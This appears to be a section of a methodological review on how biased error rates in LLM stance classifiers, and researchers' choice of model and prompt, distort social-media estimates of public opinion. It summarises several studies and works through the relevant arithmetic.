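The available evidence suggests that the errors fall unevenly, although much of it comes from models that are now old. Uneven errors can change which side appears to be ahead. Suppose 120 people write in favour of a congestion charge and 80 write against it. If a classifier reverses the label of a fifth of each group, it counts 112 for and 88 against, so supporters still lead, but by less. If it reverses a third of the supporters and a twentieth of the opponents, it counts 84 for and 116 against, which makes opponents look like the majority even though its accuracy is nearly the same (78%, compared with 80%).

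Error rates can also change over time. A study of Reddit posts about the Israel–Gaza war, also called *Whose Side Are You On?*, corrects its estimates for labelling errors, assuming that error rates stay constant. It acknowledges that this assumption could be wrong if rhetoric or topics changed during the period, and that cultural bias may affect some groups more than others.

### Positive and negative tone

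Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection*, measured uneven errors in GPT-3.5 Turbo and LLaMA-2 70B, both several generations old by now. (This is a different group from the one that built P-Stance.) Their measure is the standard deviation, across the labels, of recall (the share of each label's texts that the classifier finds). For K labels it is

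recall deviation = √[ (1/K) × sum over labels of (recall of the label − mean recall)² ]

Here is an invented example with 100 texts that are positive in tone:

| Correct label | Texts | Labelled correctly | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| For | 50 | 45 | 0.90 |
| Neutral | 20 | 14 | 0.70 |
| Against | 30 | 15 | 0.50 |

The mean recall is 0.70, and recall for the three labels differs from it by 0.20, 0 and −0.20. The standard deviation is √[(0.04 + 0 + 0.04) / 3] = 0.163, or 16.3 on the 0 to 100 scale that Li and colleagues use. A classifier with the same recall for every label would score zero.

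The measure does not show which side the classifier recognises better, so it would still be 16.3 if the classifier found 90% of the opponents and 50% of the supporters. It also rises when a classifier recognises both sides equally well but is bad at recognising neutral texts. With a recall of 90% for both sides and 30% for neutral texts, the deviation is 28.3.

Li and colleagues calculated the deviation separately for tweets with a positive, neutral or negative tone. Human annotators had already labelled the tone of the 2016 competition tweets, and GPT-4 labelled the tone of those in P-Stance.

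| Tone | LLaMA-2, 2016 tweets | GPT-3.5, 2016 tweets | LLaMA-2, P-Stance | GPT-3.5, P-Stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 22.2 | 29.4 | 33.3 | 33.8 |
| Neutral | 23.7 | 25.2 | 20.0 | 23.5 |
| Negative | 7.6 | 26.8 | 16.8 | 13.9 |

The P-Stance columns are easier to interpret because, with only two labels, the deviation is exactly half the difference between the two recalls. On positive tweets, GPT-3.5's recall therefore differed by about 68 points between supporters and opponents. For example, if it found 95% of the supporters, it would have found about 27% of the opponents. According to Li and colleagues, both models tended to answer "for" too often when the tone was positive and "against" too often when it was negative.

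In one P-Stance tweet, a Trump supporter tells Trump's critics that their "stupid attacks" won't win over voters. The model answered "against" and cited the derogatory words as its reason, mistaking hostility toward the critics for hostility toward Trump.

Tone can't be the whole explanation, though. GPT-3.5's deviation on neutral P-Stance tweets was 23.5, a difference of 47 points in recall, even though these tweets have no strong tone. Positive tweets that oppose a politician may also be hard for anyone to label, because many praise a rival and only imply their opposition. The tweet calling Jeb Bush the only sane candidate opposes Trump in this way. Allaway and McKeown's experiment is better evidence that a classifier responds to tone itself, because it reversed the tone of the same comments, but it tested a trained classifier and found much smaller effects.

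Li and colleagues also tried to correct the problem by changing the prompt. In one version, they warned the models that a sentence's sentiment may not match its author's attitude, and told them not to judge by emotion alone. In another, they gave four worked examples with step-by-step reasoning. The table shows the recall deviation averaged over the three tones.

| Prompt | LLaMA-2, 2016 tweets | GPT-3.5, 2016 tweets | LLaMA-2, P-Stance | GPT-3.5, P-Stance |
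|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task description only | 17.8 | 27.1 | 23.4 | 23.7 |
| Warning about tone | 19.2 | 23.8 | 24.9 | 23.5 |
| Worked examples | 27.5 | 18.1 | 22.8 | 22.8 |

The warning made LLaMA-2 slightly less even on both datasets. It made GPT-3.5 somewhat more even on the 2016 tweets, but macro F1 there fell from 52.8 to 51.8. The worked examples had large effects in opposite directions on the 2016 tweets and hardly any on P-Stance. A researcher couldn't have predicted any of this without labelled data.

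### Named targets

The same measure can compare targets. These are the deviations with the plain task description:

| Target | LLaMA-2 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hillary Clinton | 11.6 | 28.7 |
| Feminist movement | 24.4 | 24.2 |
| Legalization of abortion | 6.8 | 27.0 |
| Atheism | 15.1 | 5.8 |
| Climate change | 30.0 | 27.5 |
| Joe Biden (P-Stance) | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| Bernie Sanders (P-Stance) | 8.8 | 4.8 |
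| Donald Trump (P-Stance) | 15.8 | 10.9 |

Doubling the figures again for the three politicians in P-Stance shows that GPT-3.5's recall for supporters and opponents differed by about 1 point for Biden, 10 for Sanders and 22 for Trump. A study that used these labels to compare support for Biden and Trump would have nearly balanced error rates for Biden but lopsided ones for Trump.

The Biden figure also shows that a total can hide a bias. Across all tweets about him, GPT-3.5 identified supporters and opponents at almost the same rate, but in P-Stance as a whole, its recall for the two groups differed greatly among tweets of the same tone. The errors on positive and negative tweets are in opposite directions, so they can cancel out. They would no longer do so if one politician's supporters wrote more angrily than another's.

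A model can have a low deviation and still label poorly. GPT-3.5 was very even on atheism, but its macro F1 there was only 27.5. The climate change figures are uncertain because only 26 tweets in the dataset oppose that target, so a single tweet changes the recall of "against" by about 4 points.

Li and colleagues call this pattern target preference bias and attribute it to the models' attitudes towards particular people and topics. A cautious reader might not draw that conclusion from the table, because the two models had trouble with different targets, and tweets about Trump differ from tweets about Biden in much more than the name.

 

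Some of the differences between targets may come from how hard the tweets are to interpret rather than from political bias. In *Examining the Influence of Political Bias on Large Language Model Performance*, Ng, Cruickshank and Lee (2025) tested seven models on three datasets and found that performance varied mainly with the dataset, while different models and prompts did about equally well on the same data. Accuracy was also lower when the target was ambiguous.

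Telling the models to judge only the content and leave out any attitude of their own changed the average deviation across targets by only 0.2 to 1.2 points. For GPT-3.5 on P-Stance, the deviation rose.

### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated these measurements by tone and target on current models. *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest evidence, reporting F1 for each label. On Allaway and McKeown's debate comments, all four general-purpose models, run with reasoning switched off, scored lower on "for" than on "against". The difference was 4.3 points for GPT-5.6, 5.1 for Claude Sonnet 5, 7.3 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 8.4 for Qwen3.8-Flash.

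On a set of Chinese conversations, GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored slightly higher on "for", so the models don't have a fixed lean towards opposition. We also can't tell from a lower F1 whether a model gives a label too often or too rarely.

In the Chinese conversations, the models do differ clearly in the kind of error they make. Only 35 of GPT-5.6's 655 errors (5%) confused support with opposition, compared with 101 of 710 (14%) for Claude Sonnet 5 and 462 of 1,173 (39%) for Qwen3.8-Flash. The other errors all involved the neutral label. Stronger models may therefore rarely mistake supporters for opponents or the reverse, but they can still distort a comparison if they mislabel one side as neutral more often than the other.

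Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, found a large shift of this kind in three small open-weight models, Zephyr 7B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. Of 280 tweets about abortion, 67.5% were against it. Zephyr labelled only 27.9% as against, and the other two each labelled 43.9%. Even if all those labels were correct, Zephyr would have found only 78 of the 189 opposed tweets (41%), and the others 123 each (65%).

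All three models gave too many neutral labels. Kotte suggests that alignment training, which teaches a model to give acceptable answers, makes it avoid strong positions. The models differ in too many ways for the experiment to confirm this. Four versions of the prompt failed to remove the problem, and one that stressed safety and fairness lowered Mistral's share of "against" labels further, to 37.1%.

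### Dialect and readability

Errors can also depend on how an author writes. Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues (2025), in *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?*, tested this with five models that were already old when the study appeared: GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Falcon 7B and FLAN-T5 large.

The researchers used an automatic classifier to sort the P-Stance tweets into African American English and Standard American English. They sorted other posts into four levels of readability with the Flesch reading-ease score, a close relative of the grade formula in *Stance Detection Benchmark*. They then compared groups with the equal-opportunity gap:

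gap = P(predicted "for" | correct label "for", group A) − P(predicted "for" | correct label "for", group B)

Each term is the recall of "for" within one group. If a model correctly labels 40 of 50 supporters who write in one dialect and 30 of 50 who write in the other, the gap is 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20. The same calculation works for "against". A gap of zero means the model recognises the stance equally often in both groups.

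Dubreuil and colleagues found very little dialect bias overall. The exception was FLAN-T5, which was somewhat more likely to label tweets in African American English as against Trump and tweets in Standard American English as against Biden. In their abstract, they make the much stronger claim that the models associate African American English with opposition to Trump.

The average absolute dialect gap ranged from 0.04 for GPT-3.5 to 0.09 for Mistral. Chance could explain a good part of this. Only 339 tweets were in African American English, or about 56 for each combination of politician and stance. If a model's true recall is 80%, the standard error on 56 tweets is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 56), or about 0.05. The researchers averaged results across 1,000 balanced samples, but resampling the same few tweets can't add information about the group.

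Readability had larger effects on some topics. Most of the models were less likely to recognise opposition to marijuana in simply written posts than in complex ones. The gap reached −0.4 for Mistral. These models therefore tended to link simple language with support for marijuana.

This result is also based on few posts. The balanced sample had 262 posts at each level of readability across four topics, of which marijuana was the smallest. If the topics kept their original proportions, each level had about 33 posts on marijuana, about 17 of them opposed, so a gap of 0.4 would amount to about seven posts. Several models showed the same pattern, but they were all tested on the same posts, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

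The pattern varied on other topics. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 tended to label complex posts as against gay rights. GPT-3.5, Mistral and FLAN-T5 tended to label them as for Obama, while Falcon did the reverse. None of the models showed much bias on abortion. Overall, the models did not consistently treat educated-sounding writing as left-wing or right-wing.

Some models often did not answer "favor" or "against" as instructed. Llama 3 gave some other answer for 61% of the P-Stance tweets. If a model gives other answers more often for one group than another, a comparison restricted to "favor" and "against" answers will not show the difference.

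The main limitation is that the groups contain different posts. Two of the study's examples both support gay rights. The simple one asks readers to imagine being forbidden to marry, while the very complex one argues that adoption rules should consider individual circumstances. If a model labelled only one correctly, the cause could be the argument, the subject or the style.

### Changing the speaker and keeping the text

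Templates avoid this problem because the experimenter fills a gap in a sentence with different words and keeps everything else the same. *Pro-Woman, Anti-Man?* (Li and Zhang, 2024) used this approach to study gender and, according to Dubreuil and colleagues, found gender bias in BERT, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. But template sentences may not resemble the posts that researchers want to label.

Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, applied the control of a template to real text. They took 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos and changed only the party named as the speaker, as in "We Greens stand for a modern and objective immigration policy". GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B labelled five versions of each statement, one for each of four parties and one with no party named.

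Naming the Greens raised the probability of a "positive" label by 13.9 percentage points compared with naming no party, while naming the far-right FPÖ raised the probability of a "negative" label by 17.2 points. Naming the centre-left Social Democrats raised the probability of a "positive" label by 6.7 points, whereas human coders in the original version of the experiment had responded only to the Greens and the FPÖ.

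Some of these changes may not be errors. A promise of a "modern and objective" policy is vague, and a reader who knows the speaker can reasonably guess what it means. But the labels are a poor basis for comparing the parties' views on immigration, because they partly reflect the models' existing associations with each party. Agreement with human coders also varied by party. Krippendorff's alpha, which equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.68 between GPT-4o and the human coders on statements attributed to the Social Democrats, but only 0.37 on those attributed to the FPÖ.

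*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested how dialect affects judgements other than stance, including anger and toxicity. It used two versions of 20 short messages expressing confrontation or frustration, one in Standard American English and one with the same content in African American Vernacular English (AAVE). All 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, labelled the AAVE versions as angry more often, by 15 percentage points on average. Eighteen of the 19 also labelled them as toxic more often, by an average of 9 points.

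These results give a reason to expect errors in stance as well. If a model rates a dialect as angrier, and uses anger as a sign of opposition, it will label too many of that dialect's speakers as opponents. The rewritten messages also used "ain't" and multiple negation, and some classifiers may associate negative words with the label "against". However, Törnberg didn't test stance, and Dubreuil and colleagues found that dialect had little effect on it in real tweets.

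To settle the question, researchers could take real posts in each dialect whose stance is known and ask people who speak both dialects to rewrite each post in the other one. Other readers would check that the rewrites kept the original stance. Researchers would then be comparing two versions of the same post, so a difference in labels couldn't come from a difference in argument, and they would need fewer posts to detect it.

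The direction of the changes would matter most. If rewriting 200 posts into a dialect moved 15 labels from "for" to "against" and 14 the other way, the model would be unstable but show little bias in either direction. If it moved 25 to "against" and 4 to "for", the same number of labels would change, but the dialect's speakers would look more opposed than they are.

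## How do wrong labels distort an estimate of public opinion?

A short formula shows how much wrong labels distort a study's figure for the share of posts in favour of a policy, such as a congestion charge. The simplest version covers two labels.

### The measured share

Suppose every post is either for or against the charge. Let p be the true share of favourable posts, a the proportion of favourable posts that the classifier labels "for", and b the proportion of opposed posts that it labels "against". (So a and b are the recall of the two labels.) The posts labelled "for" then come from two places. Favourable posts with correct labels make up pa of all posts, and opposed posts with wrong labels make up (1 − p)(1 − b). The measured share, q, is the sum:

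q = pa + (1 − p)(1 − b)

Take 1,000 posts, half of them favourable, and a classifier that recognises 85% of each side. It labels 425 of the 500 favourable posts "for", along with 75 of the 500 opposed posts:

q = 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.50

The measured share is exactly right even though 150 labels are wrong, because the 75 supporters the classifier missed cancel out the 75 opponents it labeled as supporters.

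They don't usually cancel. Kloos, Karch and colleagues (2023), in *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning*, derive the same formula and show that, for any fixed a and b, the measured share is correct at only one true share:

p₀ = (1 − b) / (2 − a − b)

For a = b = 0.85, p₀ is 0.15 / 0.30 = 0.50, so the estimate in the first example was correct only because opinion was evenly divided. At any other true share, a classifier that does better than guessing gives an estimate between the true share and p₀.

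#### When one side's language changes

Now suppose supporters of the charge adopt a new slang term or spelling that the classifier handles badly, which lowers *a* from 0.85 to 0.75. Opponents write as they did before.

q = 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.45

Support appears to have dropped by five points, and opponents appear to be in the majority, though no one has changed their mind. The same change in language can also hide a real shift. If true support rose to 58% while *a* fell to 0.75, the measured share would be 0.58 × 0.75 + 0.42 × 0.15 = 0.498, and a study tracking opinion over time would report no change.

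The share of supporters' posts that are labeled correctly could plausibly fall by ten points, but that would be a sizeable drop. If a quarter of supporters used the new term, the classifier would have to mislabel an extra 40% of their posts to cause it. Some edits have reduced trained classifiers' accuracy by a comparable amount in experiments, but those experiments altered every text, often at the words that mattered most.

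#### Comparing two groups

Many studies compare groups instead of reporting a single share. Suppose 60% of posts by city residents and 40% of posts by suburban residents favour the charge, and the classifier again correctly labels 85% of the posts on each side in both groups.

| Group | True share | Calculation | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 0.60 | 0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.15 | 0.57 |
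| Suburbs | 0.40 | 0.40 × 0.85 + 0.60 × 0.15 | 0.43 |

The gap shrinks from 20 points to 14. Subtracting one group's formula from the other's gives the general rule:

measured gap = true gap × (a + b − 1)

Here the multiplier is 0.85 + 0.85 − 1 = 0.70. It would be 0.50 for a classifier that correctly labelled 75% of the texts on each side, and zero for one that guessed. As long as a and b are the same in both groups and the classifier does better than guessing, the comparison understates the gap but correctly shows which group has more support.

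That reassurance no longer holds when error rates differ between groups, and some of the evidence on tone, targets and speakers suggests that they do. If the classifier recognised only 60% of suburban opponents, perhaps because they were sarcastic, the measured share in favour in the suburbs would be 0.40 × 0.85 + 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.58. The suburbs would appear slightly more favourable than the city.

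#### Adding a neutral label

With three labels, the measured share of "for" also includes neutral posts that the classifier mislabels. This matters a great deal when most posts are neutral. Suppose the totals in the Reddit study of data centres were correct, with 12% of posts in favour and 57% neutral. If another classifier got everything right except for 5% of the neutral posts, which it labelled "for", the measured share in favour would be

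0.12 + 0.05 × 0.57 = 0.149

or nearly a quarter too high. The classifier would still have an accuracy of 97%.

### Why a larger sample doesn't help

Kloos and colleagues illustrate the problem with a classifier that detects solar panels in satellite images. It correctly labels 98% of roofs with panels and 97% of roofs without them. In a city of 1,000 houses, 100 of which have panels, it detects 98 of those but also wrongly labels 27 of the other 900 as having panels. It therefore counts 125 houses with panels, which is 25% too high. In a city of 10,000 houses, 1,000 of which have panels, it counts 1,250, which is also 25% too high.

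The formula for q doesn't include the sample size n, so adding more posts reduces the random variation around q but doesn't change the effect of the error rates on q. For the slang example, where the true share is 50% and the measured share is 45%, the table shows the usual 95% confidence interval for a random sample of each size.

| Posts | Measured share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
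| 100 | 45% | 35% to 55% |
| 1,000 | 45% | 42% to 48% |
| 10,000 | 45% | 44% to 46% |
| 100,000 | 45% | 44.7% to 45.3% |

Only the smallest study's interval includes the true value. The others would find a statistically significant majority against the charge, and the largest study's result would appear the most certain. This is a particular problem for automatic labelling, because its main attraction is making very large samples affordable.

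### Why high accuracy doesn't rule it out

Accuracy counts both kinds of error together, whereas the distortion in a total depends on the difference between them. Here are two invented classifiers, applied to posts that are evenly divided:

| | a | b | Accuracy | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 85% | 50% |
| Classifier 2 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 90% | 58% |

The second classifier is better at labelling posts but worse at measuring opinion. Hopkins and King (2010), in *A Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science*, pointed out that most automatic methods try to label individual documents correctly, while social scientists generally want the proportion in each category. Jerzak, King and Strezhnev (2023), in *An Improved Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science*, add that counting labels can produce more biased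 proportions even as the percentage of correct labels rises. Some methods estimate the proportions directly, without labelling each document. But these can be less accurate when the meaning of language changes between the training texts and the new ones, as Jerzak and colleagues acknowledge, so they wouldn't necessarily handle new slang well.

Accuracy limits how wrong an overall share can be. If 5% of the labels are wrong, the measured share can't be more than five points from the true one, even if every error is in the same direction. The same limit doesn't apply to comparisons between groups. Suppose a study has 1,000 posts, 100 of them from rural users, and exactly half of the posts in each group are favourable. If the classifier mislabels all 50 favourable rural posts and no others, its accuracy is 95%, but the measured share is 0% among rural users and 50% among everyone else.

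This extreme example illustrates the warning in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) that a language model with 95% accuracy can cause bias of any size if its errors are related to what the study is about. The paper also notes that, without human labels to check against, the choice of model or prompt can change an estimate's sign as well as its size.

The balance between false positives and false negatives varies from model to model. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) found that only GPT-5.2 matched human annotators' balance. Other models flagged too many texts about border control and economic competition. Two teams could therefore choose models of similar accuracy and publish different totals from the same posts.

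*Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) reviewed 48 studies that used trained text classifiers and concluded that the field largely ignored the bias that wrong labels cause.

### How often do wrong labels lead to wrong conclusions?

The formula shows how given error rates can distort an estimate. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often labels from real models lead researchers to a wrong conclusion.

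The study used 37 annotation tasks from 21 datasets, including stance, topic, ideology and hate speech. Eighteen models labelled the texts with five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. The models came from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and GPT-4o families, and the open-weight ones ranged from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters.

Baumann and colleagues then wrote 2,361 hypotheses, each stating that a label is more common in one group of texts than in another. For example, tweets that mention Trump might be more likely than other tweets to present content moderation as a problem. They tested each hypothesis with the human labels, then with the labels from each combination of model and prompt. They counted a difference as significant if its p-value was below 0.05, meaning that a difference at least that large would arise less than 5% of the time if the label were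 equally common in both groups.

They treated the result from the human labels as correct, and counted three kinds of wrong conclusion:

- a false positive, where only the model's labels give a significant difference
- a missed difference, where only the human labels do
- a reversed difference, where both do, but in opposite directions

The overall risk is

risk = (false positive rate + missed rate + reversed rate) / 2

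The risk is the sum of the three error rates divided by two, because it averages the error over two types of hypothesis. The false positive rate applies to hypotheses without a real difference, and the other two rates apply to hypotheses with one. For GPT-4o, the risk is (26.3% + 31.7% + 4.3%) / 2, or about 31%.

| Model | Overall risk | False positive | Missed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31% | 26% | 32% | 4% |
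| Llama 3.1 70B | 32% | 26% | 32% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 29% | 37% | 7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50% | 26% | 59% | 16% |
| Random labels | 53% | 8% | 93% | 4% |

The strongest models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses, and the smallest for about half, which is hardly better than labelling at random. Larger models did better, but with diminishing returns. In the Llama family, going from 1 to 8 billion weights lowered the risk of a wrong conclusion by 14 points, and going from 8 to 70 billion lowered it by only another 5. None of the 18 models is recent, and we can't infer from the experiment how much lower the risk is for current ones.

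#### What kind of errors are these?

If a classifier made errors at the same rate in every group, it would shrink the differences between groups. This would explain many of the missed differences, but it would rarely create or reverse one. Random labels, which are unrelated to the group, gave false positives only 8% of the time. The models gave them at least 26% of the time, which suggests that their errors often depended on the group. Baumann and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by adding random errors to correct labels. For several models and tasks, the model's labels led to more wrong conclusions than random errors did at the same F1 score.

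Some of the wrong conclusions are less serious than they sound. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.06 and the model's labels give 0.04, the result counts as a false positive, even though the two estimates are practically the same. Baumann and colleagues therefore tested whether the two estimates differed significantly from each other. For GPT-4o, the estimates differed significantly in 61% of all wrong conclusions but only 45% of false positives. More than half of its false positives could therefore be borderline results that a few labels made significant. Researchers who reported the size of the difference and its uncertainty would be misled less often than the rates of wrong conclusions suggest.

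Even when GPT-4o's labels correctly gave a significant difference in the right direction, the estimated size of that difference was off by 40% on average. Only 2.7% of these estimates were within 10% of the size found with human labels.

Here too, high accuracy did not reliably prevent wrong conclusions. On one task, which asked whether children's essays mentioned being a housewife, some combinations of model and prompt had an F1 of 93% but led to wrong conclusions half the time. This was weighted F1, which gives common labels more influence, so a model could have scored well despite doing badly on a rare label.

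The data may also make the models look better than they would in practice. Where several people had labelled a text, Baumann and colleagues generally kept it only if all the annotators, or a clear majority, agreed. This tends to exclude ambiguous texts, which a real collection of posts would include.

#### The two stance tasks

Two of the 37 tasks were about stance. In one, the models labelled 557 tweets as for, against or neutral towards repealing Section 230, an American law central to content moderation. In the other, they labelled 1,793 passages from news articles by whether each passage agreed that global warming is a serious concern. The table shows the overall risk.

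| Model | Section 230 tweets | Global warming passages | All 37 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25% | 23% | 31% |
| GPT-4o mini | 28% | 17% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22% | 30% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 28% | 22% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30% | 33% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52% | 58% | 50% |

For the larger models, the risk was roughly one in four for stance, somewhat lower than for the average task. The ranking of these models isn't very informative, because each column is based on only 25 ways of splitting the texts into two groups.

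For those 25 divisions, Baumann and colleagues split the stance texts by keyword, by length or at random, and used no information about who wrote them. A study of public opinion would more likely compare regions, age groups or parties. A model's errors could depend more or less on these characteristics than on length. The figures are the best available on how stance labels affect conclusions, but they don't measure the risk for the comparisons that opinion researchers care about most.

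Better labels helped only slightly on both tasks. The correlation between a configuration's F1 and whether its conclusions were wrong was −0.15 for the tweets and −0.20 for the news passages.

### Accidental errors and deliberate misuse

Baumann and colleagues use the term "LLM hacking" for reaching a wrong conclusion because of the choice of model, prompt or settings. The name comes from p-hacking, where a researcher tries different statistical analyses until one gives a significant result. In LLM hacking, the labels change while the analysis stays the same. It can be done on purpose, or it can happen by accident when a researcher picks a reasonable prompt that gives a wrong result.

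For accidental errors, the type of prompt hardly mattered. Baumann and colleagues used a regression to predict which conclusions would be wrong. Whether the prompt contained worked examples and how detailed it was together accounted for about 0.1% of the variation that the regression explained. Whether a test had found a significant difference accounted for 57%, the task for 21%, and F1 for 8%.

Deliberate misuse was still easy. For 94.4% of the hypotheses without a real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. Where there was a real difference, at least one combination hid it for 98.1% of the hypotheses and reversed it for about 68%.

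These findings are compatible because they concern different things. The regression tests whether one type of prompt leads to more errors than another on average, while a dishonest researcher only needs one configuration that gives the desired result for one hypothesis. Suppose a researcher tests ten hypotheses, and there is no real difference in any of them. Prompt A gives false positives for the first three, and prompt B for the next three. Both prompts are wrong 30% of the time, so the choice of prompt explains none of the variation in errors. But a researcher who can choose the prompt for each hypothesis can get false positives for six of the ten.

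The regression could also have missed much of the prompts' effect. It explained only 15% of the variation and didn't include the exact wording, so the effect of a particular paraphrase on a particular hypothesis would be in the unexplained 85%. It also counted F1 separately, even though a model's best and worst prompts for a task differed by more than ten F1 points on average.

The 94.4% figure applies to a researcher who can choose among all 18 models, including some very weak ones that a reviewer might question. With only the seven strongest models, false positives were possible for 69.7% of the hypotheses. That is still high, but lower than it would be if errors were independent. Seven models with five prompts each make 35 configurations, and if each had an independent 26% chance of a false positive, at least one would almost always produce one. For about 30% of the hypotheses none did,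 so the strong models must often have agreed. Because these figures allow a choice of model as well as prompt, it's unclear how often a researcher could produce a false positive by rewording the prompt for a single model.

Results obtained this way often depend on one model. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* tested seven configurations that had produced a manipulated result with one model.

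This 2026 paper reports that six of the seven no longer did so with the first eligible model released afterwards. Seven is a small number, but the result suggests that many such findings come from quirks of one model rather than from the texts.

### What does this imply for edited posts?

Baumann and colleagues changed the model and the prompt but not the posts, so their experiment doesn't show how often misspellings, slang or rewording would lead to a wrong conclusion.

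Part of this result also applies to edited posts, because a statistical test uses only the labels. If edits such as misspellings changed the same labels as a reworded prompt did, the conclusion would change in the same way.

The error rates don't carry over from one kind of change to the other, because a new prompt applies to every post in the study, while a new spelling affects only the posts that contain it. A new spelling will therefore usually change fewer labels, but if one side or one group uses it much more than the others, the changes will be mostly in one direction. In the formula, a new prompt can change both a and b, while one side's slang may lower only a, as in the example where measured support fell to 45%. Edited posts could therefore distort the estimate more per changed label.

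Researchers could measure this with the same design by keeping the model and prompt fixed, editing some of the posts without changing their meaning, and repeating the statistical tests. They would need to edit one group's posts more than the other's, because editing both equally would miss the most harmful case.

### What if people word their posts to change the count?

People may also change their wording deliberately to influence a classifier. Some may want to hide their views from whoever is collecting the posts, the situation Dogan and colleagues studied. Others may want to make a campaign look weaker or stronger than it is.

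The arithmetic is the same as for slang, but a small group can shift the estimate only so far. In a study of 1,000 evenly divided posts, changing 50 labels moves the measured share from 50% to 45%, which turns a tie into a ten-point lead. The same shift would take 40 changed labels in a study of about 800 posts, like the one on data centres, and 50,000 in a study of a million. A larger sample therefore offers some protection if the number of people doing this stays the same, but none if that number grows in proportion to the sample.

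When people hide their views out of fear, the direction of the error is predictable. Suppose a government measures support for a policy that half of the posts oppose, and critics word their posts so that b falls from 0.85 to 0.75. Measured support rises to

0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.55

The government would see a majority in favour, and the error would be largest where critics had the most to fear.

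Other users would notice little, because they could still tell what each author thinks. Only the total would be wrong, and a measured share of 45% could come from a real loss of support, new slang or deliberate wording. Earlier tests of the classifier wouldn't identify the cause, since they would have measured a and b on posts written before people changed their behaviour. Once people know this kind of distortion is possible, those who dislike an accurate result also have an easy reason to dismiss it.

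It is uncertain how well this would work in practice. People who post usually don't know which model or prompt a researcher will use, and the test with the next model suggests that a trick that works on one model may fail on another. But that test was about researchers' configurations, and the edits that Dogan and colleagues developed against BERT worked nearly as well on Twitter-RoBERTa. Those two models are closely related, so the result may not extend to large language models. Still, an edit that makes a word hard to recognise could plausibly affect many classifiers, unlike a carefully chosen prompt, which may work on only one.

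## Would accurate labels measure public opinion?

Suppose a classifier labelled every post about the congestion charge correctly, whatever the spelling or slang. The count would summarise the posts accurately, but it could still be a poor estimate of what the city's residents think. Most residents haven't posted about the charge, and some of those who have may not have written what they really think.

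*Enhancing user stance detection on social media using language models* (Bhattacharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a stance, generally a public statement, from an attitude, a private evaluation. Sometimes the public statement matters, as in *Mapping the Winds of Stance Dynamics using Potential Landscape Models* (2026), which analyses posts by prominent figures, whose words reach a large audience whether or not they believe them. But a study of public opinion is meant to measure attitudes. In a survey described in *Silence and Noise* (2026), participants on average reported a gap between their private beliefs and what they say on social media, and an inclination to conform. About 29% said they amplify their opinions.

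### Comparing people's tweets with their survey answers

*(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys* (Joseph, Shugars and colleagues, 2021) measured this gap directly by linking 1,372 tweets by 1,129 Americans to the same people's survey answers on four targets. The online survey ran repeatedly during 2020 and early 2021, and 14% of its respondents gave their Twitter usernames.

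The table shows how they turned the answers into stances, with the share of respondents in brackets.

| Target | For | Neutral | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | Voted or would vote for Trump (32%) | Unsure (8%) | Voted or would vote for Biden (60%) |
| Masks | Closely followed advice to wear one (66%) | Anything in between (18%) | Called masks ineffective or did not follow the advice at all (15%) |
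| Lockdowns | Strongly approved of four measures, on average (60%) | Anything in between (37%) | Strongly disapproved, on average (3%) |
| Vaccines | Vaccinated or extremely likely to be (43%) | Anything in between (44%) | Extremely unlikely to be vaccinated (14%) |

Five of the researchers labelled the tweets by hand, so the results don't depend on any classifier. Two of them labelled each tweet, and a third settled disagreements. They also recorded how confident they were, and were supposed to choose "very confident" only if the tweet stated a stance explicitly.

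When both annotators were very confident, they agreed on almost every tweet. When only one was very confident, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was still between 0.7 and 0.9. At least one annotator was very confident for 72% of the tweets about masks, 60% of those about vaccines and 52% of those about Trump, but only 39% of those about lockdowns. For the other 61% of lockdown tweets, alpha was 0.40, which is too low for the labels to be reliable.

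Joseph and colleagues then compared the labels with the survey answers, leaving out tweets for which either annotator was "not at all" confident. People whose survey answers were for masks, for vaccines, against Trump, or for or against lockdowns nearly always had tweets with the same label. Among people with a clear survey answer, tweets labeled "for Trump", "against masks", "against vaccines" and "against lockdowns" each matched the survey more than 90% of the time.

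Opposite answers were more common with the other labels. About 30% of the people whose tweets were labelled as for masks or vaccines had given the opposite answer in the survey, and about 25% of the people whose tweets were labelled as against Trump had done the same.

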